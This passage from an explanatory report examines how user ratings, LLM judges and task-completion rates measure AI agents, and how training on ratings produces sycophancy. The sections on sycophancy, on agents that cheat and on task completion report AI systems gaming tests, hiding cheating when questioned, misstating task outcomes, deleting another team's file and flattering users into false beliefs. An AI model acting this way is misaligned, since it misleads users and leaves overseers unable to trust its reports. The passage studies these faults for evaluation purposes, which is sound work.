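Each of these averages comes from only a dozen or so conversations, so the exact order is unreliable. The contrast between the two kinds of damage is large, though, and makes sense because readers penalised the faults visible in the text but missed the one that wasn't visible.

A much cheaper signal, which the researchers call the completion bit, did detect the six-step version. It records only whether the conversation reached a normal end. Across the 12 versions, its correlation with task success was 0.87, slightly above the 0.80 of an LLM judge that cost $0.60 per decision. It worked because the researchers had broken the agents by cutting them off. Among 1,485 failures by the 25 ordinary agents, 96.5% ended normally after the agent did the wrong thing, so the completion bit would have caught only about 50. It is useful as a free check for agents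 being cut off, but it would miss nearly all other failures.

### Giving a judge the missing evidence

The LLM judge described earlier saw the agent's actions and the company's policy. Keeping only the conversations it accepted cut the failure rate from 40.2% to 20.0%. A second judge, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, played an ordinary shopper, saw only the visible messages and scored how the conversation felt. Of the conversations it rated as satisfying, 32.7% had failed. The shopper judge's AUC was 0.49, against 0.73 for the policy-aware judge.

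Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that an evaluator's access to evidence matters more than its capability. That is plausible, but the two judges also had different instructions. The policy-aware judge had to put policy and task resolution first, while the shopper had to ignore both. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evidence and how much from the instructions. Either way, the practical advice for an operator is to show the judge the log and ask whether the task got done.

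Even then the judge makes mistakes, such as giving the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7. Averaging the scores of four judges didn't reduce the 31% error rate on agents of similar quality, because the judges tended to make the same errors. The only fix that worked was leaving a pair of agents unranked when the gap between their scores was small enough to be noise. This cut the error rate to 14.8%, but left at least half of the close pairs unranked.

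The researchers also tried to repair the judge by reweighting its scores for different types of customer. The correlation with success rose from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data they had used for the adjustment, then fell to 0.68 on a type of customer they had held back. They therefore recommend leaving the judge as it is and finding out where it can be trusted, a procedure they call calibrate-then-trust:

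1. Run a representative set of agents on tasks with verifiable checks, and compare the results with the judge's scores. This shows how far apart two agents must be before the judge orders them reliably.
2. Use the judge for comparisons in that range, and the free completion bit after every change.
3. Repeat the verifiable test when the judge or the simulated customer changes, when the agents are of a new kind, or when two candidates are too close to separate.

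The retailer could go ahead with its new version based on the judge's scores alone if that version scored far above the old one, but would have to check the refunds in its payment records if the two scores were close. The study supports the separate parts of this procedure on benchmark tasks, but doesn't test the procedure on live customers.

### Why average ratings can still rank systems

Other studies find that satisfaction tracks quality fairly well. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) had 776 people each talk to one of seven voice assistants for ten minutes and then rate the experience. Unlike the readers in *GAUGE*, these people rated their own conversations, and many had a task such as booking a flight. The researchers also scored each assistant on a benchmark of 40 separate tasks. Across the seven assistants, average satisfaction correlated with benchmark score at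 0.85.

That correlation is based on only seven systems, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.98. GPT-4o-audio and Qwen3-Omni tied on the benchmark at 0.575, but users gave the first 4.98 out of 6 and the second 4.21. Still, the weakest assistant on the benchmark was also the least popular, and the two with the highest satisfaction were at or near the top of the benchmark.

The correlation is between averages for whole systems, while the *GAUGE* result is about single conversations, so both can be true. Suppose the retailer tries three versions of its system on 1,000 customers each, and within each version, satisfied and dissatisfied customers are equally likely to have had their problem solved.

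| Version | Problem solved | Customers satisfied | Solved among satisfied | Solved among dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| All three together | 70% | 70% | 72% | 66% |

Across the three versions, the correlation between the averages is 1. Within any one version it is zero, and across all 3,000 conversations it is 0.06. The averages rise together because a better model tends to solve more problems and also to write more clearly and understand requests the first time, and those last two are what the customers notice. Averaging over 1,000 people removes the effects of individual moods and leaves the difference between the versions. Inferring from such averages that a satisfied customer's problem was probably solved is an example of the ecological fallacy.

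In *GAUGE*, the judge that played a shopper did no better than chance on single conversations (AUC 0.49). But the same judge's average scores ranked pairs of agents correctly about 90% of the time when their success rates were at least ten percentage points apart, and 70% of the time when they were closer.

The ranking holds only while correctness and the qualities users notice improve together. An operator breaks that link by changing only the tone of its replies, or by training a model on the ratings, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 update.

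Differences between groups of users can also hide the link. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users of seven chat assistants, recruiting most of these users from online technology communities. ChatGPT users who had started with it as their first AI tool rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had switched from a competitor, although both groups were rating the same product. This gap is larger than most differences between products, but it can't all be attributed to habit, because people who switch may differ from those who don't.

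### What a complaint adds

A two-star rating doesn't show what went wrong, but users who explain their rating sometimes supply information that nobody else has. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* tested this by planting errors in good answers. One altered answer gave a command for deleting inactive accounts from a database, but the condition limiting it to inactive accounts had been removed, so it would delete every account. A language model then tried to improve each answer, with or without a comment from a simulated user.

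The larger of two models repaired 86% of the answers without the comment and 96% with it. Even a comment that said only that the answer was wrong, about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, raised the larger model's rate by 3 percentage points and the smaller model's by 10. These comments were always accurate because the model that planted the error also wrote them. Real users are less reliable, so the experiment shows how useful a correct complaint is, but not how often complaints are correct.

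The researchers therefore repeated the test with comments from real chats. The larger model now resolved 70% of the problems without the comment and 89% with it. For the cases where only the answer written with the comment solved the problem, they had a stronger LLM judge choose between the two answers. It picked the corrected answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. In the other cases it chose the uncorrected answer or called a tie. A possible reason, based on an analysis of the planted errors, is that the models made more style changes without a comment, and the judge seemed to favor those changes.

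The result for real chats needs some caution because it relies on an automatic check of whether a problem was solved. Human annotators agreed well with that check on the planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on the real chats (kappa 0.24).

A specific complaint is better evidence of a fault than a high rating is of a correct result. A customer who writes that the agent refunded the wrong order has named a fault that the retailer can look up, whereas a five-star rating shows only that the customer hasn't noticed one. A retailer could sensibly investigate every specific complaint without treating the absence of complaints as proof of quality.

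Some complaints are about the user's preferences. In the real chats, a language model classified just under half of the comments as useful for anyone who asked the same question. The rest applied only to the particular user, such as a comment that a pasta recipe should be vegan when the user hadn't mentioned this before. Neither a better model nor an expert reviewer could have guessed that.

### What users are in a position to judge

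Users are the best source on how an interaction went for them. The dissatisfied participants in the voice-assistant study mostly complained about robotic speech, stilted conversation and long-winded answers, problems that checking a database would not have revealed. Copilot's users also disliked long responses. Users also know how much effort an interaction took and whether an answer addressed what they asked.

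Users can say whether they found an answer helpful, but this isn't the same as whether it helped. Gan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between participants' overall satisfaction and their own ratings of how effectively the assistant had helped them. That suggests people care about results, but both ratings came from the same person at the same moment, and someone who enjoyed the conversation may have scored everything generously. *GAUGE* had a separate check, and helpfulness ratings did no better against it than satisfaction ratings.

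Users find it harder to judge advice on a subject they don't know. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, collected questions from people whose partners were using technology to spy on or harass them. Experts assessed the answers of four chatbots, two of them built for victims of partner abuse. They found 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and 60% lacked critical safety warnings. In eight cases, a chatbot recommended a VPN to someone worried about spyware on a phone. A VPN encrypts internet traffic, but it doesn't remove spyware or stop it from reading the screen. A user who doesn't know this may well feel safer after installing one.

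The researchers also surveyed 114 people who had experienced such abuse about whether they could act on the answers. Some found them "overwhelmingly long" or hard to follow, and others said they couldn't afford the suggested steps. Several worried that the advice ignored how an abuser might react on discovering that the victim had followed it. This last concern is about safety, which these people could judge because they had experienced the danger themselves. Users can therefore judge more than style. They can judge whatever their own knowledge and situation allow them to check, including some things that experts overlook.

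Even expert users don't always check the output. Copilot's users were programmers and still accepted code locations that were mostly wrong, probably because finding the right ones would have meant searching through an unfamiliar program. The retailer's customers can reliably report that the agent was rude, that they had to repeat their order number three times or, once the parcel arrives, that the shoes are the wrong size. But they can't tell whether the agent quoted the current returns policy or failed to mention a discount they could have claimed, so the retailer has to check its own records for those errors.

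## What happens when a system is tuned to please its users?

The retailer might want to use its ratings to improve the system as well as to monitor it. Suppose a customer asks to return shoes she has worn outdoors, which the policy forbids. She would probably rate a reply that wrongly promises a refund higher than a correct refusal. Satisfaction carried no information about success in *GAUGE*, but here the wrong answer would get the higher rating, and training the system on ratings would teach it to promise such refunds. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

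### Why optimisation widens the gap

One way to optimise for ratings is best-of-N selection. The system drafts N replies to each request, a second model predicts each draft's rating, and the system sends the draft with the highest predicted rating. In a hypothetical example, 20% of drafts are wrong. Nine requests in ten are about parcels, where customers can see the tracking page and prefer correct answers. The rest are for refunds that aren't allowed, where customers prefer the wrong answer.

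| Drafts per request | Wrong replies about parcels | Wrong replies about refunds | Wrong replies overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 59% | 6% |
| 16 | almost 0% | 97% | 10% |

With four drafts, a parcel reply is wrong only if all four are wrong, which has a probability of 0.2⁴ = 0.16%. A refund reply is wrong if any of the four is wrong, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%. Ratings rise with every extra draft. From one draft to four, they rise because overall errors fall from 20% to 6%. From four to sixteen, ratings keep rising even though errors increase to 10%.

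This is Goodhart's law applied to ratings. If the retailer had compared ratings with correctness on ordinary drafts, it would have found that they usually matched. But a draft can also score well for other reasons, such as agreement, praise or a confident tone, and the harder the system selects for ratings, the more often it sends drafts that score well without being correct. Selecting hard for task completion can similarly produce agents that cheat to finish tasks.

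Training changes the model itself, with a similar effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on people's choices between answers. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this process:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

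β is the strength of the training pressure, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing answers receive one point more reward than corrections. Agreement then rises to 40% at β = 1, 65% at β = 2 and 83% at β = 3. If agreeing answers received one point less, agreement would fall to 8% at β = 1.

Whether light training makes a model agree with false claims more often depends only on whether agreeing answers earn more reward on average than corrections. Under heavy training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to increase agreement, even if corrections earn more on average. A reward model that looks safe under light training may therefore be unsafe under heavier training. If the model almost never agrees with false claims to begin with, there is little agreement for training to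 amplify.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and his co-authors added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, such as a wrong answer that the user was "really not sure" about. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. For those prompts, best-of-N selection made agreement more common as N grew, and for the others it made agreement rarer, much as in the retailer example with refunds and parcels. Because every question included a planted mistake, the 30% to 40% isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

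As a remedy, the paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of one point would keep agreement at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they don't test it in training. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained with the penalty may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

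### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the chatbot's memory of its users, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

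It is easy to see how harmless changes could add up to this. Suppose an agreeing answer scores two points lower than a correction on the primary signal but five points higher on user ratings. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the agreeing answer comes out behind, at 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 5 = −0.6. If a second change of the same size raises their share to 40%, it comes out ahead, at 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 5 = +0.8. (These weights are invented.)

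Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's usual tests on fixed sets of prompts and of an A/B test with a small number of users generally looked good. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more worried about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It weighed the testers' doubts against the good test results and decided to launch.

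The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and let some volunteers try new models earlier.

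The case is only limited evidence that training on thumbs ratings makes a model sycophantic, though it is often presented as proof. OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update also launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The case is stronger evidence about measurement, because A/B tests on real users favoured a model that OpenAI began to withdraw four days after launch. The expert testers did better, but we can't tell from one success how often their doubts are false alarms.

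### Do people prefer flattery?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots side with their users and how this affects people. They gave 11 models requests for personal advice and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did (apparently percentage points, since the paper reports differences from a human rate of 39% on general advice questions). They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

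Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants then compared a sycophantic AI with one that disapproved of the user's actions. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit readers had judged their side to be wrong, and read a single reply from the AI. In the third, they chatted with the AI for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

| Effect of the sycophantic AI | First experiment | Second experiment | Live chat |
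|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Repair meant, for example, apologising or changing one's own behaviour. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first experiment and the live chat, they said they were 13% more likely to return to the AI for similar questions. Making replies warmer or more neutral didn't significantly change people's views of the conflict, so a friendly tone can't explain the harm. Some participants described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair".

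The live chat experiment is the most realistic, but nobody established who had been at fault in those conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so part of the difference in ratings may come from people disliking criticism rather than enjoying flattery.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps separate these explanations because it included an ordinary chatbot. The researchers gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. Each of 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. In a separate automated test, the researchers repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions and recorded how many final answers were correct.

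| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Satisfaction compared with the objective version (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | – |
| Default: no special instructions | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 |

Users were least satisfied with the most accurate version. Satisfaction did not differ significantly among the other three, so an operator who replaced the default with the strongly sycophantic version could not have told from the ratings that accuracy under challenge had fallen from 60% to 9%. However, because extra flattery did not significantly raise satisfaction, ratings may push a model towards the default's level of agreement but not much further.

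These participants discussed matters of opinion, and accuracy was tested separately, so they weren't choosing wrong answers over right ones. They also found the objective version less respectful, so they may have disliked how it disagreed more than the disagreement itself. In a second experiment, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written. The quality of their final drafts, as scored by an LLM judge, did not differ detectably between versions. But the tasks were fairly easy and the model could only give feedback, which limited the harm sycophancy could do.

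Training a model to be kinder may make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that tuning models for warmth raised their error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief.

### Approval in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined real-world conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could undermine users' judgment by leading them to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows whether any harm followed.

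A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Moderate cases were more common. False beliefs most often involved sycophantic validation, such as the AI replying "CONFIRMED" to users who thought that colleagues or government agencies were conspiring against them.

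To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings for these conversations with the average for the whole sample.

| What the conversation affected | Approval when there was moderate or severe potential | Approval when there were signs that it had happened |
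|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Users tended to approve of these conversations until they had acted on them. Some sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. But people who had adopted false beliefs kept giving high ratings even afterward, presumably because they still thought the beliefs were true.

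The reversal is partly built into the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret, among other signs, to identify harmful actions and value judgments. People who say they regret following advice will tend to rate it badly. The higher approval in the middle column doesn't have this problem, but it is only observational. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and each rating covered a whole conversation. People with personal problems might also rate more generously in general, although the pattern was consistent across subjects.

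Changes over time are even harder to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year. But as models improve, fewer people may report simple mistakes, which would raise that share even if troubling conversations had not become more common. Users may also have grown more willing to discuss personal problems with a chatbot.

Users' apparent liking for disempowering replies doesn't automatically carry over to the model. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to draw out such replies and used a standard Anthropic preference model to select the best of up to 32 answers. Selection did not substantially raise the rate of disempowering answers, but it did not substantially lower it either, even though Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

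### How much of the blame belongs to ratings?

Some researchers think human preferences get too much of the blame for overly agreeable chatbots. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a correct factual claim.

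Small average gaps can mislead, because optimisation can make a system worse on one kind of request while improving it on others. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, the gap was 23.4 points when users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, it was −2.3 points for the same kind of claim. The annotators' instructions and the mix of examples also differed, so it isn't clear whether the people or the procedures caused the difference. In either case, developers can influence how much flattery their preference data rewards.

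*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at successive stages of training. Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. After that stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

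A developer therefore can't expect to eliminate sycophancy just by leaving ratings out of training. But the study doesn't contradict OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o case, because these models learned from fixed collections of preferred and rejected answers, while OpenAI added ratings from live users. The effect of such ratings depends on their weight and on what else the reward contains.

Replacing users with an LLM judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and his co-authors trained a small model with judges instructed to emphasise values such as empathy and supportiveness in their scoring. The resulting model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with judges told to play those values down. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

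Sycophancy can also increase without any training. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points. The retailer could cause the same problem by giving its system a summary of each customer's history and opinions, even if it never used ratings as a reward.

### Using a thumbs-down as a warning

Investigating thumbs-downs is safer than training a system to avoid them, even if most mark real faults, as OpenAI believes. Suppose the retailer receives 100 thumbs-downs, of which 80 follow real faults and 20 follow correct refusals. A reviewer who checks them against the policy finds the 80 faults and sets the other 20 aside. Training on all 100 would also teach the system to stop making correct refusals.

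Some developers use positive reactions as a reward, alongside other checks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicts how often users will give a chatbot's replies a "Love Reaction". Across ten past updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate. The model is good at forecasting what people like, but this correlation is little evidence that the answers were right. The paper warns that the prediction, used alone, would mainly reward a positive tone, and recommends combining it with separate checks for qualities such as factuality and safety.

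### Would longer-term satisfaction be safer?

In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. The idea is that people will judge advice more accurately once they know how it turned out.

*RLHS* (2025) tested this with people who used a chatbot to help them decide whether to buy something. They rated it right after deciding and again after learning more about the outcome. Satisfaction fell significantly between the two ratings for a model trained on immediate feedback, but not for one trained on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account. The second model's first ratings were slightly lower, so an operator comparing only the first ratings could have picked the wrong model.

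Later ratings take time to collect, so operators may prefer to measure whether users come back, but return rates have the same problem. Love Reactions correlated with long-term retention even though they mostly captured positive tone, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more inclined to return to the AI that had flattered them. People may also come back because they have grown dependent on a system or have no alternative.

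A later rating helps only if the user has found out the truth by then. The Claude users who adopted false beliefs kept approving of the conversations that had encouraged those beliefs. If the retailer surveyed its customers a month later, it would hear from people whose promised refunds had never arrived. But if the system had wrongly told a customer that she didn't qualify for a discount, she would probably be just as satisfied as before.

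## What does a task completion rate count as complete?

Someone has to choose the rule for what counts as complete, and the common rules can classify the same conversation differently. Task completion still looks more objective than satisfaction because it counts what a system did rather than how people felt about it.

### Five rules for one refund

Suppose a customer has returned a $60 pair of shoes and a $20 belt, and asks the retailer's AI agent for her money back. The agent submits a refund to the payment system for the shoes but not the belt, then tells her that both refunds are on their way. She thanks it and closes the window.

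This task leaves the customer $20 short, but it would count as complete if the rule were that the agent says it is complete, that the conversation ends without a crash or a cut-off, or that the customer confirms she got what she wanted. An LLM judge might also accept it, even with access to the log, since the judge that Bodhwani and colleagues tested missed a similar omission in the T-shirt order. Only a verifiable check that compares the payment records with what the retailer owed her would show the shortfall.

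The rules also give different rates for a larger batch. Here are 1,000 invented refund requests:

| What happened | Requests | Agent says so | Ends normally | Customer confirms | Judge accepts | Check passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund, customer confirms | 420 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct refund, customer leaves without a word | 200 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
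| Incomplete refund, customer confirms | 100 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Refund announced but never sent, customer leaves without a word | 60 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Correct refusal | 140 | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Customer gives up partway | 80 | no | no | no | no | no |
| **Completion rate** | 1,000 | 78% | 92% | 52% | 86% | 76% |

The agent's account gives a completion rate of 78%, close to the 76% from the payment records, but only because two errors nearly cancel out. The agent counts 160 refunds that were incomplete or never sent, and leaves out 140 correct refusals. If the retailer relaxed its returns policy and those refusals became correct refunds, the agent's figure would rise to 92% while the figure from the payment records stayed at 76%.

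Agents sometimes misreport the outcome of their work. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on web browser tasks, such as comparing products or booking a stay. In runs that scored worse than a reference run of the same task, the agent's final message misstated the outcome 45% of the time when the task was to find information and 26% of the time when it was to take an action.

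A normal ending is even weaker evidence. The completion bit in the Amazon audit flagged only 3.5% of failures, and a support conversation can also end normally when somebody closes it without a solution. An LLM judge does better if it has the right evidence. Two people who checked Li and colleagues' judge agreed with it 86% and 88% of the time on whether a run had met a requirement.

### What belongs in the denominator?

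In the 76% completion rate, a correct refusal counts as a completed task and a customer giving up counts as an uncompleted one. Other definitions are defensible. Suppose 90 of the 140 refusals were for items the policy excludes, and the other 50 were for purchases from another shop, which are outside this agent's scope.

| What the retailer counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, with only correct refunds as successes | 620 ÷ 1,000 | 62% |
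| All requests, with correct refusals as successes too | 760 ÷ 1,000 | 76% |
| The same, without customers who gave up | 760 ÷ 920 | 83% |
| The same, without out-of-scope requests either | 710 ÷ 870 | 82% |
| Only requests where the agent announced a refund | 620 ÷ 780 | 79% |

Leaving out customers who give up is risky, because a bad agent makes more people give up. If the 100 customers with incomplete refunds had lost patience and left early, the rate without abandoned requests would have risen from 83% to 93%, even though no more customers had got the right result. Out-of-scope requests are safer to exclude, as long as the agent doesn't decide which requests are out of scope. If it does, every difficult request it wrongly turns away drops out of the denominator.

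The operator also has to decide what counts as one task. Chen and colleagues divide each coding session into work segments, which run from a user's command until the agent stops. If a programmer gives ten commands and the agent carries out nine, the completion rate by segment is 90%, but the program may still not run.

Partial credit causes a similar problem. Li and colleagues scored tasks that involved finding information by the share of requirements the agent met, but marked tasks that involved an action as pass or fail. The agent that refunded the shoes but not the belt would score 50% by the first method and zero by the second. An answer can also earn a high partial score and still be of little use. One simulated user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers, and the agent suggested pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage. The suggestion met three of the four requirements,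 but the user gave it two out of five.

### Does it work every time?

A completion rate is an average, so it doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same task. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed. If each attempt has an 80% chance, independent of the others, then for four attempts:

pass^4 = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41%

If each refund independently has an 80% chance of being handled correctly, a customer who asks for four in a year has a 41% chance of getting all of them right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which for four attempts is 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8%. It makes sense for some programming tasks, where a good test can pick out the attempt that worked, but not for refunds, because the retailer can't make several attempts at the same refund and keep the best one.

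The 41% holds only if every task is equally hard. Agents with the same average can differ a lot:

| Tasks | Average completion | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 80% of the time | 80% | 41% |
| Half always succeed, half succeed 60% of the time | 80% | 56% |
| 80% always succeed, 20% always fail | 80% | 80% |

The agent in the bottom row is easier to manage because the retailer can find out which requests it fails and send those to a human. The agent in the top row might fail on any request.

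To tell these agents apart, an operator has to repeat each task. If an agent passes six of eight runs of a task, there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and in 15 of them all four passed, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15 ÷ 70 = 21%. The operator then averages the estimates for all its tasks. Raising the observed 75% pass rate to the fourth power instead gives 32%, but this method overestimates on average because a lucky pass rate raises the result more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

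### Checks that pass bad work

A verifiable check can be wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular tests of AI agents. In seven, a positive result did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. Seven also had tasks that an agent might pass without the skill being tested, or fail despite having it.

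One of their examples comes from τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark in the Amazon audit. Some of its airline customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that sent only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o that tried to help passed 35%.

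The retailer's check has the same weakness. An agent that ignored every customer would score 14%, because 140 of the 1,000 should not get a refund. Testing a do-nothing agent is an easy way to find out how much of a score an agent can get without doing any work. The retailer could also require the agent to explain a refusal before counting it as a success.

Other checks test too few cases. KernelBench, a benchmark for programs that run on graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its automatically generated inputs weren't varied enough. Some functions, for example, return zero for every negative number. If the test uses only negative numbers, a program that always returns zero will pass.

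Work that passes the tests may also not be good enough for the people who have to use it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in open-source software. It asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into such projects, to review 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

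The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI approval rates by 0.68, so an approval rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across five models, the average success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgment than by the tests.

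Some rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. An agent could probably fix many of these changes after a comment from the maintainer, as human programmers do, but the agents had only one attempt. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

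Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that passed the tests clearly rose, but the share that maintainers accepted hardly did. Many changes that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality, so the higher completion rate reflected little increase in work that maintainers would accept.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also make a check pass without doing the work properly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this behaviour, reward hacking, as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

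How often agents cheat depends greatly on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). These rates come from test scenarios, so they don't measure what share of an operator's own completed tasks is false.

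Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A check that measured only the free space would have counted this as a success. For the same reason, Zhu and colleagues recommend that checks also cover things the agent should have left alone. If the retailer checked only whether a refund existed, an agent could pass by refunding everyone who asked.

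Cheating can also make the worse of two versions look better. A version that completes 65% of its tasks honestly and passes the check on another 15% by cheating would score 80%, higher than a version that completes 75% and never cheats.

Agents often cheat when they know that only the tests count. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated.

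Agents can't be relied on to admit cheating when asked afterwards. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports on cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which every model tried to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, and the models often didn't admit it when questioned. Human reviewers and LLM judges can miss cheating too, so Efroni places known loopholes in the tasks and automatically detects when an agent uses one. This reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes, but an agent may find others.

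### Checks that fail correct work

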